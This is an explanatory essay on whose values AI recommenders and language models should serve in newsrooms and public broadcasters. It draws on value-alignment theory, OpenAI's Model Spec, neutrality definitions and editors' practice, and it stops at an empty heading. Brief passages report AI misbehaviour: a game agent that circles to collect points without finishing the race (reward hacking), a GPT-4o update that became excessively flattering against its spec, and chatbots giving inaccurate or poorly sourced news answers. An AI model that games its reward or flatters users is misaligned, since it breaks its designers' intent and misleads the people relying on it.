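# Whose values should an AI system serve in news media and other public-interest institutions?

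## What does it mean for a newsroom's AI system to serve someone's values?

A public-interest institution is an organisation whose stated purpose is to serve the public as a whole. Public broadcasters, newspapers and public encyclopedias all count, although many newspapers also have to turn a profit. Public service media, such as the BBC in Britain and NRK in Norway, are the narrower group of broadcasters and online services with public purposes set by law or charter. The market may not serve these purposes, which can include providing news in a minority language. People in the field call them the remit.

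Remits vary a good deal. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), to which Europe's public broadcasters belong, holds that no generic definition exists and that each country has to settle its own. But according to the Council of Europe, the case law of the European Court of Human Rights obliges any state that creates public service media to guarantee a pluralistic service. An editor can use judgement to apply a word like "pluralistic", but software that ranks stories needs something closer to a number.

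A news recommender is software that selects and orders news items for a reader. *Incorporation of Journalistic Approaches Into Algorithm Design* (Bastian, Trilling and Makhortykh, 2026) sorts recommenders into four kinds. Popularity-based recommenders rank stories by clicks, as in the "most read" box on a news site. Collaborative filtering offers a reader what people with similar habits have read. Semantic filtering offers articles whose content resembles the reader's earlier choices. Hybrids combine several of these signals.

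Newsrooms also use language models, AI systems that developers train on large amounts of text to write, summarise and answer questions. NRK, for instance, publishes article summaries generated by OpenAI's software. Many people now skip the newsroom's own site and ask a chatbot instead. One in five Britons uses AI to get news, according to a survey by the media regulator Ofcom, reported in Ponsford's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (2026). In the Reuters Institute's international survey, 10 per cent of respondents use chatbots for news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

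An AI system serves someone's values when its output regularly favours what that person or group considers important, whether or not anyone intended it. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi (2026), in *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way*, compared Reuters, the BBC and The Guardian and found that each deploys AI in line with its funding and editorial values. But an organisation's declared values are only one influence on what its software does, because different people control the several points at which values enter.

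### Where the values enter

Values first enter an AI system through its training data. A language model picks up patterns from the text its developer collected, including which subjects get attention and in what tone. A recommender typically learns from logs of past behaviour, so the people who clicked most last year help shape what everyone sees now. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) asks what data an AI system should draw its conception of values from, and whether those data should include the behaviour of people who are plainly unethical. Whoever assembles the data answers that question in practice, even without considering it.

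The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers. Somebody has to tell the raters what counts as good, including whether an answer about a disputed policy should give both sides equal space and when the model should decline to answer. A newsroom that rents the finished model also gets these decisions. Members of the House of Lords raised a similar worry about distribution in a July 2026 hearing, recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *BBC charter renewal* (2026). Viscount Colville, who had worked at the BBC for 27 years, described a public fear that if BBC programmes depend on American platforms, "their terms will underpin the values of the PSB [public service broadcasting] system".

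The most visible choice in a recommender is its objective, the quantity the software tries to maximise. Bastian and colleagues contrast optimising for clicks, in the hope of selling subscriptions, with optimising for better-informed citizens, which requires the newsroom to work out how to measure whether a citizen is informed. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (2026) notes that most systems optimise for engagement, which may come at the expense of wider organisational or social aims. Even a "most read" box rests on the questionable assumption that the stories people click on most are the ones that matter most to society.

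An objective that includes public value needs a public-value score for every story, so somebody has to label the stories. At Swedish Radio the journalists do this, while the Dutch broadcaster NPO polls its audience (*Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders*, 2025). Some values don't lend themselves to labelling. In *Towards a Normative Perspective on Journalistic AI*, Helberger, van Drunen and colleagues (2022) give the example of a newsroom that wants to give marginalised voices more room. No data field marks a voice as marginalised, and drawing up a list of such people could stereotype them and might break European data protection law, which restricts the processing of sensitive personal data. The newsroom can promote less popular voices instead. Helberger and colleagues think this is still better than optimising for engagement, and they are probably right, but some of those voices may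 belong to powerful people.

When a newsroom uses a language model, much of the choice of values happens in the instructions. In *Public Service Algorithm*, Mel and Noir (2025) used language models to rate news articles on four criteria (diversity, in-depth analysis, forward-looking content and cross-border relevance), each with its own written prompt. The choice of criteria and the wording of the prompts define the values in practice. For example, even a well-reported article about one town's council budget would presumably score low on cross-border relevance. Prompts are also harder to inspect than a ranking formula, which anybody can read to work out what it will do. A newsroom can reword a prompt as often as it likes and, as Bastian and colleagues point out, still be dealing with a black box.

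Finally, the people who test a system choose what counts as doing well. Mel and Noir compared the models' ratings with those of experienced editors from European public service media and found a promising match, so a model passes their test by agreeing with editors. A panel of readers, or of people who have given up on the news, might have set a different standard. Researchers on recommenders traditionally tested how accurately a system predicts a user's next click, and a recommender can score very well on that without showing anyone anything about the council. According to Advanced Television, the EBU and the BBC found in October 2025 that 45 per cent of AI assistants' answers about the news had significant issues. That figure also depends on what the testers counted as a significant issue.

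### Two stories and one weight

A small example shows how much can hang on one of these choices. Suppose a recommender gives each story a score:

Score = w × predicted clicks + (1 − w) × public value

Predicted clicks and public value both run from 0 to 1, and so does w, the weight on clicks. A celebrity story has predicted clicks of 0.9 and a public value of 0.2. A story about the council budget has predicted clicks of 0.4 and a public value of 0.8. The story with the higher score goes at the top of the page.

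| Weight on clicks (w) | Celebrity story | Budget story | Top of the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.48 | Celebrity |
| about 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.58 | Tie |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.64 | Budget |

The celebrity story leads by 0.5 on clicks, and the budget story leads by 0.6 on public value. If clicks have weight w and public value has weight 1 − w, the scores are equal when 0.5w = 0.6(1 − w), which gives w = 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. The celebrity story ranks higher when w is above that value, and the budget story when it is below.

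Changing the labels can change the ranking, just as changing the weight can. At w = 0.5, the budget story wins by 0.60 to 0.55. If the people who rate public value give it 0.6 instead of 0.8, its score drops to 0.50 and the celebrity story ranks first again, even though w is the same. A newsroom could therefore debate the weight publicly and at length, yet leave the real decision to whoever assigns the labels.

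An engineer can implement a choice of w, but engineering cannot justify that choice. An engineer might run one experiment to find the w that sells the most subscriptions, and another to find the w with which readers do best in a quiz on the council's finances. The two weights could easily differ. To choose between them, the newsroom still has to decide how much it wants subscribers and how much it wants informed residents.

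### Gabriel's two halves

Value alignment means making an AI system act on chosen values. Gabriel divides this work into a technical part, encoding values so that the system reliably does what it should, and a normative part, deciding which values, if any, to encode. Getting the software to rank stories correctly at w = 0.4 is technical work, while choosing 0.4 is a normative decision.

Choosing values and encoding them can each go wrong independently. Gabriel describes an AI agent that learned to play a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, by maximising its score, and went round in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race. The designers knew what they wanted but had encoded something else. A newsroom that used article length as a stand-in for public value could similarly fill its front page with long, dull pieces.

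Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis" that engineers can build the machinery now and load in the values later, because the building method may limit which values will fit. Many AI systems learn by maximising a numerical reward. That suits moral theories on which the right act is the one that produces the most good. It suits rights much less well, since a right is supposed to hold even when breaking it would bring a larger benefit. The scoring formula has the same problem. At w = 0.8, a false but irresistible story with a public value of 0 and predicted clicks of 1 scores 0.8 and beats both of the others. An editor who thinks a newspaper must never knowingly publish a falsehood cannot express that with a weight like w, and needs a separate rule that removes the story before the scoring begins.

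Some researchers have hoped to avoid the normative question of which values to encode by having systems infer values from what people do. Gabriel replies that someone must still decide whose conduct counts, which data to use, and whom to leave out. People can also be mistaken, so a record of their choices does not establish what anyone ought to do. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, found normative research comparatively rare and mostly abstract. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray et al., 2024) still lists the process for defining values and resolving trade-offs among stakeholders as an open problem for recommenders. Gabriel looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, and for a fair way of arriving at them, rather than trying to discover the true morality and program it in. People will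 go on disagreeing about what the true morality is, and encoding one view would impose it on everybody else.

### Baum's three questions

One seemingly fair approach is to build the system around the views of society as a whole. Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, calls this "social choice ethics" and argues that it settles much less than it seems to (Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*). Society has many possible aggregate views, depending on whose values count, how those values are identified, and how they are combined.

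Standing is the question of whose values count. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its passengers. The passengers may like speed, but everyone else has to live with the extra pollution, and the car's design gives them no say. Similarly, a recommender that learns from clicks gives heavy weight to frequent users and none to people who have stopped reading the news, the people the stories are about, or the residents who will live under a council budget that few voters read about. Baum adds that designers easily leave out children and future generations. The question remains even if designers don't consult society, because a product manager who picks w alone is the only person with standing.

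A newsroom also has to decide how to measure people's values. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that watches her will learn to speed, and a car that asks her how she ought to drive will learn to save energy. Either could reflect her true view. Many newspaper readers are probably like this. They click on the celebrity story but tell a survey that they want more coverage of the council, so the newsroom has to decide which to believe. It could also ask what readers would want after thinking the matter through, alone or in a group, but Baum warns that groups are prone to groupthink and that long reflection sometimes leads people to extreme conclusions. People can also manipulate what the newsroom measures. Bastian and colleagues mention fake clicks and likes, and Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers how people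 could bias AI systems by manipulating the societal values that those systems copy.

Aggregation, the combining of many judgements into one, causes trouble even when everyone has standing and has answered honestly. Baum uses a voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, and it carries over easily to a news site. Three readers rank three kinds of story:

- Reader X: local politics, then foreign news, then sport.
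- Reader Y: foreign news, then sport, then local politics.
- Reader Z: sport, then local politics, then foreign news.

Two of the three readers prefer local politics to foreign news, two prefer foreign news to sport, and two prefer sport to local politics. Whichever topic the site puts first, a majority would prefer another. Asking how strongly each reader feels can break the deadlock, but then someone has to compare the strength of different people's feelings. Some people also hold values that they refuse to trade for anything else. Averages can also hide disagreement. A public value of 0.8 for the budget story could mean that every rater gave it 0.8, or that half gave it 1.0 and half gave it 0.6, and the formula treats the two cases alike.

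Baum argues that designers cannot leave these questions to the system, because any process for answering them already needs a starting answer. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum concludes that the case for social choice is weak and that the three questions deserve attention instead. Calling the case weak may go too far. An electoral roll that includes women is better than one that leaves them out, and people can give reasons why, even though somebody had to draw up the first roll. But the argument does show that a newsroom which says "we just follow the public" has already answered the three questions without saying so.

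### Why the question is sharper in a newsroom than in a shop

An online bookshop's recommender has its own weight w, which might balance profit against customers' satisfaction. Few people worry about who sets it, because a customer who dislikes the suggestions can buy elsewhere and the shop never claimed to represent anyone.

A public-interest institution does claim to act for everyone, which has to include people who would never choose it, so pleasing its regular users cannot be enough. What it shows its users also affects other people. Someone who never saw the story about the council's budget still votes in the council election, and the result affects their neighbours too. *Public Values in /media*, from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on automated decisions, calls a well-functioning media system a precondition for people to exercise their rights as free and equal citizens. Helberger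 and colleagues point out that human rights law recognises this role by giving journalism special protection, which comes with duties.

People who must pay for a system can also reasonably ask what it is for. A British household that watches live television or the BBC's iPlayer has to pay the licence fee, whatever it thinks of the BBC's choices. This argument doesn't apply to a newspaper funded by sales and advertising, whose owner can say that readers know the paper's leanings and are free to buy another. That is a fair reply to readers, but it doesn't address how the paper affects their neighbours.

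The BBC may soon need to answer this question. In August 2026 its director general, Matt Brittin, proposed a "public service algorithm" (Satellifacts, *BBC : le DG Matt Brittin, ex-Google, propose la création*, 2026). Timandra Harkness, writing in UnHerd (2026), asked what the algorithm's editorial guidelines should be.

People disagree about whose values the system should serve. The easiest answer is that nobody has to choose, because a neutral system would be enough. Brittin told the Lords committee that "Technology is neutral", though its chair doubted that many people in the creative industries would agree. Developers could set the values, since they understand the systems best and already make many of the decisions. So could editors, who have professional standards and are responsible for what they publish, or the audience, with each reader's preferences determining what that reader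 sees. Stakeholder theory would include everyone who affects the organisation or is affected by it, from advertisers to the people in the stories. Theorists of democracy start from what self-government requires of the news, and they disagree about that because they disagree about what democracy is. Some of them would let citizens decide after hearing evidence and debating the question with one another.

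## Can a news organisation avoid the choice by using a neutral system?

A newsroom cannot avoid picking a set of values by buying a system without any, because a language model comes with its developer's choices built in, and the customer can undo only some of them. The idea of a neutral system still has an obvious appeal for a broadcaster with a duty to be fair to everybody, and Brittin's remark to the Lords committee that technology is neutral suggests that one is possible.

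### What a newsroom gets with the model

OpenAI sets out its choices in the Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it did so because models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

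Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. A "developer" here is a customer who builds something on the model, such as a broadcaster that runs its summaries on OpenAI's software. A reader who types a question into the broadcaster's chatbot would be the user.

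When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher rank. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had five ranks. The commentator Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

| Rank | What it contains | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules | No customer or user |
| System | OpenAI's rules for a particular product or type of user | Only OpenAI |
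| Developer | The newsroom's instructions, and some defaults | The newsroom can change the defaults |
| User | The reader's requests, and some defaults | The newsroom or the reader can change the defaults by asking |
| Guideline | Weak defaults | Even a hint from the context is enough |

Objectivity is a user-level default, which a newsroom or a reader can override. Under the 2025 text, a model that gets a question about euthanasia should describe the laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, but it should say plainly that slavery is wrong. On disputed topics, it should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidential support. In one of OpenAI's examples of an override, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The model then tells a user that it doesn't believe in affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the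 user may not know why. The 2026 revision keeps this arrangement. A newsroom or a reader still has to ask explicitly for a slanted answer, and the model should not give one merely on a guess that they would like it.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI imposes firm limits only where people need protection, which leaves newsrooms plenty of freedom. Some of those limits could still matter to journalists. Mowshowitz points out that the new version's explanation of what root rules are for puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information. Newspapers sometimes expose private information because their editors judge that the public ought to have it, but those editors cannot change the rule in the model.

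The defaults probably matter more than the limits in everyday use. An editor writing a prompt for article summaries will think about length and tone, and perhaps two or three sensitive subjects. On everything else, the model follows OpenAI's defaults. OpenAI's purposes also differ from a newsroom's. In 2025, its stated goals included protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm, which is reasonable for a company but isn't part of any broadcaster's remit.

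A newsroom also cannot rely on the Spec alone, because models don't always follow it. *SpecEval* (2025), an evaluation of how well models follow their developers' specifications, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering even though the Spec prohibited this at the time. OpenAI admits that its current models don't fully follow the Spec. It has also asked the public where they disagree with the new balance.

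OpenAI conceded in 2025 that its principle of objectivity may be controversial, because the model may stay neutral on matters that some people consider morally wrong. It also called refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda". By that account, a newsroom that had its chatbot avoid politics to stay neutral would still be taking a position.

### Which journalists does a model resemble?

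The Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants. *Going with the Mainstream* (Kang, Vos and colleagues, 2026) examined which journalists' values a model actually reflects. The researchers gave the August 2024 version of GPT-4o 39 questions from the Worlds of Journalism Study, an international survey of journalists. Twenty-four questions were about the journalist's role, such as how important it is to scrutinise those in power. Four were about ethics and eleven about truth and knowledge. The researchers told the model to assume that it was a journalist and that the year was 2023, then compared its answers with those of 3,677 real journalists (1,326 in the US, 1,130 in the UK and 1,221 in Germany).

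They scored the resemblance from 0 to 1, based on how far a group's answers would have to shift to match the model's. If everyone in a group answers 4 on a five-point scale and the model answers 5, the gap is one step out of a possible four, so the score is 0.75.

Across all questions and countries, GPT-4o's answers were closest to those of journalists who were politically centrist, worked full-time, had a bachelor's degree and worked for employers with a background in television. They were less similar to those of right-leaning journalists, part-timers and journalists without a degree. The researchers found no notable difference between men and women. By country, the answers were closest to those of German journalists.

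The finding about centrists overlaps with the finding about Germans, because 483 of the 688 centrists in the combined sample were German. In the British sample, the model was closest to left-leaning journalists (0.80), followed by centrists (0.77) and the right (0.75). These gaps are modest, but some individual questions produced larger ones. On the statement that things are either true or false with nothing in between, the model scored 0.93 with German centrists and 0.80 with the German right. Kang and colleagues observe that German centrists hold views on journalism similar to those of left-leaning journalists in Britain and America, so a model that follows the mainstream can look centrist in one country and left-wing in another.

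Kang and colleagues don't claim that the survey answers carry over to news writing, and a questionnaire can't show how a model would summarise the council's budget. They tested only GPT-4o, which is now old, and they warn that other versions may differ. The answers also depended on the instruction to be a journalist. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the main set of answers scored 0.85 against a run in German, but only 0.55 against a run without that instruction. So the survey partly measured how GPT-4o plays the role of a journalist, and a newsroom's own prompt might lead it to play that role differently.

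The human answers alone cast doubt on the idea of a neutral model. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement that professional standards should always determine what is ethical for journalists, regardless of the situation. On the five-point scale, agreement averaged 4.3 in Germany and 3.2 in the US. An answer from a model somewhere between the two would be another opinion about professional standards, and it wouldn't fit either country very well.

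### Who decides once the tool is in use?

Even if a newsroom promises that an editor will check everything, the editor may not stay in charge, according to *FAccT-Checked*, a review of 209 works on journalism and AI (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026). The review divides editorial authority into decision rights (who chooses what to publish), epistemic warrant (whose claims to knowledge people accept as legitimate) and responsibility (who has to answer for the result). A traditional newspaper held all three, but *FAccT-Checked* argues that AI separates them.

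Within a newsroom, some authority shifts from journalists to the model even if nobody announces this as a policy, because people tend to trust automated output, the model's text imitates the house style, and questioning a tool built into the workflow takes extra time. Authority also shifts to the vendors that supply the models and the platforms that distribute the news, because news organisations depend on these companies' infrastructure and mostly lack the money and expertise to build their own. How dependent they are varies with their size.

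Suppose a regional paper uses a rented model to summarise its council reporting, and the vendor replaces the model with a new version. The summaries now open with the effect on taxpayers instead of the effect on services. Nobody at the paper chose this, and an editor who compares each summary with its article will find no errors. The vendor now partly decides what the summaries emphasise, but angry readers will still complain to the paper. As Kang and colleagues put it, the journalist still bears the editorial responsibility.

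Sorrentino and colleagues acknowledge that their review is interpretive and that another team might have organised the same literature differently. The review describes a trend and does not measure how much authority any particular newsroom has lost. A large organisation that tests each new version before adopting it could presumably keep more authority than the regional paper does. But to test for a slant, it must first decide what a good summary would emphasise, which is the choice it hoped to avoid. Editors have also tried to re-align models with their own standards, which requires the same decision.

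### What better accuracy would fix

When people ask a chatbot for the news, no editor checks the answer before they read it. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an October 2025 study by the EBU and the BBC, journalists from 22 public service media organisations in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They rated about 3,000 answers and found a significant issue in 45 per cent of them.

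The headline figure of 45 per cent combines several kinds of fault. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, were the most common and appeared in 31 per cent of answers. Twenty per cent had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. Some answers still named Francis as pope after his death. Fourteen per cent lacked important context. These shares add up to more than 45 per cent because a single answer could have several faults.

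Most of the problems with accuracy and sourcing have little to do with anybody's values. Francis was no longer pope, and left-wing and right-wing readers alike want a link to lead to an article that supports the claim. Context is different because the raters had to judge what a reader needed to know, and they judged as professional journalists from public broadcasters. They also had to use judgement when they assessed whether the assistants separated opinion from fact and whether they added opinions of their own.

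The tests date from mid-2025, and the companies have replaced those models several times since. The study already noted some improvement since a BBC test earlier that year. Newer models may well make far fewer factual mistakes, but people can still disagree about what context an answer needs. An assistant could report every figure in the council's budget correctly and leave out that most of the savings come from care homes. Whether that omission counts as a significant issue depends on what the answer is for.

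### Maximum equal approval

Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, accepts that true statements can mislead and that no AI system can be free of values. But he thinks neutrality can mean something more modest and still be useful. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), he first rejects two simpler definitions.

A "neutral" system could mean one that is objective or one that influences nobody. Instructing a system to "just present the facts" doesn't specify which facts matter most or how to interpret them. Avoiding influence is also difficult. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which Yujin Potter and colleagues had people talk about politics with several language models. The conversations moved people of all political leanings towards voting for Biden, by up to two percentage points. Engineers could train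 a model until this effect disappeared, but it would then resist every change of mind in its users, even those with good reasons behind them, and might hide important information or lie to prevent them.

Stray proposes judging AI answers on controversial topics by what he calls maximum equal approval. Researchers show possible answers to people on each side and ask whether each answer fairly includes their view, given that it may include other views too. People can approve an answer even if they disagree with it or would have written it differently. The best answer has the highest approval rate that is equal across the sides. The idea adapts Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which editors aim for a text that all the major participants in a dispute can accept as an accurate account of their views.

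Suppose a council wants to close two libraries, and a reader asks the local paper's chatbot whether the council should. Researchers test three answers on supporters and opponents of the closures.

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 60% |
| C | 70% | 62% |

Under maximum equal approval, B beats A because A pleases the supporters at the opponents' expense. Counting approval across all residents could favour A instead. If 70 per cent of residents support the closures, 68 per cent of all residents approve of A (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40) and only 60 per cent approve of B. Maximum equal approval protects minorities by giving each side the same weight whatever its size, which Stray considers an advantage.

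Answer C shows that the definition needs refining. More people on both sides approve of C than of B, but C's approval rates are unequal, so B ranks higher on a strict reading. Stray also describes the aim as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously. On that reading C ranks higher, since at least 62 per cent of each side approve of it. This is surely the better version, because rejecting C benefits nobody.

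Somebody also has to decide who the sides are. Stray defines a side as any group with a major position in the debate, and says researchers can find such groups in data, for example by clustering people's opinions. He admits that deciding which groups are significant is perhaps the hardest part of the scheme, and that practical tests may only be able to include three to five. People could also game the system by making a position look more popular than it is. In the library case, splitting the opponents into those who would raise council tax and those who would cut the roads budget changes the test, and perhaps the winning answer.

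A harder case arises when one side rejects a fact. Suppose the courts have found no fraud in an election, but many of the loser's supporters believe there was some. An answer that says the count was sound might get approval from 90 per cent of one side and 10 per cent of the other. It would lose to an answer that treated the matter as open and got 45 per cent from each. Stray can reply that the survey question is narrower, so the loser's supporters could agree that an answer describes their case fairly even if it also reports that the courts dismissed it. He also argues that people who care about accuracy will refuse to approve of sloppy answers, and that when a fringe belief starts to affect many people, it is better to let it "fail on the merits" than to ignore it.

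Those are good replies if people answer the question Stray wants to ask, but he cites evidence that they often don't. People who feel strongly about a topic see even careful, balanced coverage as biased against them, which researchers call the hostile media effect. Stray suggests that for a question like whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, the best available answer might win approval from only 20 per cent of each side. An editor could reasonably refuse to let people who will reject any accurate account decide how an election result appears. The 2025 Model Spec would handle that case differently, since it ties a view's share of attention partly to the evidence for it. OpenAI and Stray offer different forms of neutrality, so a newsroom would have to choose between them.

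Both camps in the library dispute might also approve of an answer that leaves out people on neither side, such as the teenagers who do their homework there, because neither camp has thought about them. Stray's standard for a significant group includes views that are consequential to many people, so a careful researcher could add the teenagers as a third group. But the researcher has to notice them first, and the method doesn't help with that.

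For a newsroom, the scheme's narrow scope may be the greater limitation. It applies only to answers on controversial questions, so it doesn't help decide whether the library story should appear above the celebrity story, and readers may not divide into sides over that. Stray defends the scheme on moral grounds, as a way of showing equal respect to people who disagree. That makes it a plausible default for a public broadcaster's chatbot, but a broadcaster that adopts it is still choosing a value.

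### A government's definition of neutral

Governments can also define neutrality. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets conditions for the language models that US federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful and prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

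The case for the order is that the government, as a customer, has good reason to want accurate tools, and private buyers remain free to choose something else. The order cites real failures, including a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. It also mentions a model's answer that nobody should misgender another person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's 2025 Spec includes nearly the same dilemma and lists as correct the answer that misgendering one person to stop a nuclear war would be okay. Vendors can meet the rule on ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions, so the order works partly by making choices visible.

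The order defines neutrality by naming one side's ideas as the threat. Its description of DEI covers concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which social scientists study and debate. The word "neutral" gives an official little help in deciding whether an answer on hiring discrimination reports research or promotes dogma. The order would also do badly on Stray's test, since many people on the American left would not agree that it treats their views fairly. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, objected that the order gives AI companies a financial incentive to avoid output that might upset the administration.

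In December 2025 the White House's budget office told agencies how to write the requirements into contracts, and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. None of this binds a newspaper or a foreign broadcaster. But if a developer finds it cheaper to maintain one model than two, a newsroom in Oslo or Manchester could be using the version that meets the US government's requirements.

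## Should editors and journalists decide?

Editors chose what the public read long before software did, so a newsroom that has to pick values for an AI system could use its editors' values. The people who build the recommender or write the prompts would then follow standards that journalists set.

### Why editors have a claim

One reason to let editors decide is their expertise, much of which is tacit. An editor can see at once that a sentence doesn't belong in the paper without being able to state the rule it breaks. Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026), in *Editorial Alignment*, point out that people who describe their professional standards in the abstract tend to give the official policy or a personal rationalisation. An engineer who has only read the style guide will therefore miss a lot. Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*,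 interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product managers at nine news organisations, including the BBC and the Dutch broadcaster NOS. One interviewee described a recommender that linked a report on arson attacks at a New York synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day. The articles were related, but editors warned that the pairing might be inappropriate.

Editors also answer for what they publish. British publishers can face proceedings for libel or contempt of court, and the BBC's editors work to public guidelines on accuracy, impartiality and fairness. One person interviewed by Kareem and colleagues worked for an organisation that was very hesitant to use the word "genocide" about Israel and Gaza. A language model might put the word in a summary anyway, and the organisation would be responsible for it. It seems fair that the people who are held responsible should have control.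 But the company that employs the editors is responsible too, so its owner could use the same argument to set the AI system's values personally.

The case for editors over owners depends on independence, which *Values as Problems, Principles, and Tensions in Sociotechnical System Design for Journalism* (Nishal and Diakopoulos, 2025) describes as the ability to act without influence from forces outside journalism. An independent editor can refuse an owner who wants more subscriptions, a minister who wants kinder coverage, or readers who want celebrity stories. The paper cites research in which market-driven news organisations ran less foreign and hard news, and the countries they dominated had wider gaps in knowledge between social classes. Those countries may differ in other ways, such as schooling. The comparison is also with public service media as a whole, including their funding and legal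 duties, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from independent editors.

### From judgement to ranking

The BBC's charter calls for impartial news, support for learning and programmes that reflect the whole of the UK, but none of these has a unit of measurement. So in 2023 the BBC's recommender team had editors check the output. The editors listed awkward content, such as stories with legal, political or distressing elements, and data scientists ran it through a prototype. The editors scored and commented on the recommendations, and the data scientists adjusted the software until the scores reached a threshold. A new recommender then had to perform well for a set number of weeks before the public saw it.

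Every item in the BBC's catalogue had already passed through its editorial process, so much of the risk came from how a recommender combined items. *Navigating the responsible AI landscape* (Cools, 2025) reports an example from a BBC workshop, in which a recommender followed a serious documentary about eating disorders with a light-hearted programme on liposuction. Editors could prevent such pairings and reject a bad system. Once a recommender went live, however, the BBC judged its success by how often people clicked on its suggestions, so click rates determined which of the acceptable systems counted as best.

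Editors are now central to designing recommenders at every organisation Kareem and colleagues studied, except the two news aggregators. Almost all the interviewees rely on "business rules", explicit instructions that filter or reorder what the software recommends. One organisation makes weather stories expire. Another never uses a viewer's liking for a politics show to suggest other programmes, because it doesn't want to promote a political persuasion. Its teams have written similar rules in different ways at different points in the system, which makes them hard to manage.

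Rules like these work well as prohibitions, but they are much less useful for deciding how much foreign news a sports fan should see, because that trade-off has to be set as a number in the software.

At Swedish Radio, journalists rate the public value of their own stories. This leaves the judgement to the person who knows the story best, and a recommender can use the rating like the public-value score for the council's budget. But a reporter who has spent a month on an investigation may struggle to judge it impartially. Journalists also have a reason to rate their own work generously if the ratings affect how many people see it.

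The Dutch public broadcaster NPO had trouble turning pluriformity, roughly a good mix of views, into a number. According to Harbers, Willemsen and Rutten, in *Values in Public Service Media Recommenders*, NPO's algorithm around 2019 weighted five factors: novelty, click-through rate, personalisation, the fraction of a programme that people watched, and public values. NPO was planning a new version and wanted to promote pluriformity above all other values, but it was just one of eight values in the public-values factor. If the five factors had counted equally, and so had the eight values, pluriformity would have supplied one-fortieth of a programme's score, or 2.5 per cent.

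The public-values score came from users' ratings, so editors didn't control even that small share. NPO still polls its audience on public value. The developers didn't know how to turn pluriformity into code and didn't think it was their job. Their colleagues on the project struggled to define it precisely enough to code, partly because they knew little about programming.

A newspaper experiment offers firmer measurements. Lu, Dumitrache and Graus (2020), in *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks*, worked at *Het Financieele Dagblad* (FD), a Dutch financial daily. Its journalists, developers and data scientists settled on two values that seemed both important and feasible: recommendations should be fresh, and they should surprise the reader. The researchers tested freshness. From 25 November to 4 December 2019, they divided 1,108 long-term readers at random between the ordinary recommender and one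 that used this formula:

Score = 0.5 × predicted interest + 0.5 × freshness

The lists did become fresher. The average share of articles that changed from one list to the next rose from 94.6 to 98.0 per cent. The researchers also measured accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the articles readers clicked on were nearer the top of the list.

| Where the list appeared | Ordinary recommender | With freshness |
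|---|---|---|
| Front-page box of recent articles | 0.537 | 0.557 |
| "Missed last week" section | 0.547 | 0.534 |
| Separate page of recommendations | 0.498 | 0.474 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and Lu and colleagues concluded that a newspaper can add an editorial value without losing accuracy. This goes a little too far, because accuracy fell in two of the three places and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove there was no loss.

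The boost also weakened as the experiment went on. The formula for freshness was 1 − 1/(1 + log(1 + h)), where h is the number of hours between the start of the experiment and the article's publication. With natural logarithms, an article published at the start scores 0 and one published a day later scores 0.76. Articles published eight and nine days in score 0.840 and 0.843, so by then being a day newer barely raised an article's score. Readers of a financial paper probably want recent news anyway, and promoting pluriformity might lose a newsroom more clicks than promoting freshness would.

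An earlier test with 115 FD readers suggests that software can sometimes serve an editorial value better than editors do. FD published about 70 articles a day, and the editors' front-page selection covered 30 per cent of them. Each reader's top five recommendations covered only 12 per cent, but the lists differed between readers and together covered 77 per cent. This helps editors who want every article to find its readers, but not those who want everybody to see the same important stories. One organisation in Kareem and colleagues' study removed personalisation after six months because it went against the organisation's ethos.

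### Editing a chatbot

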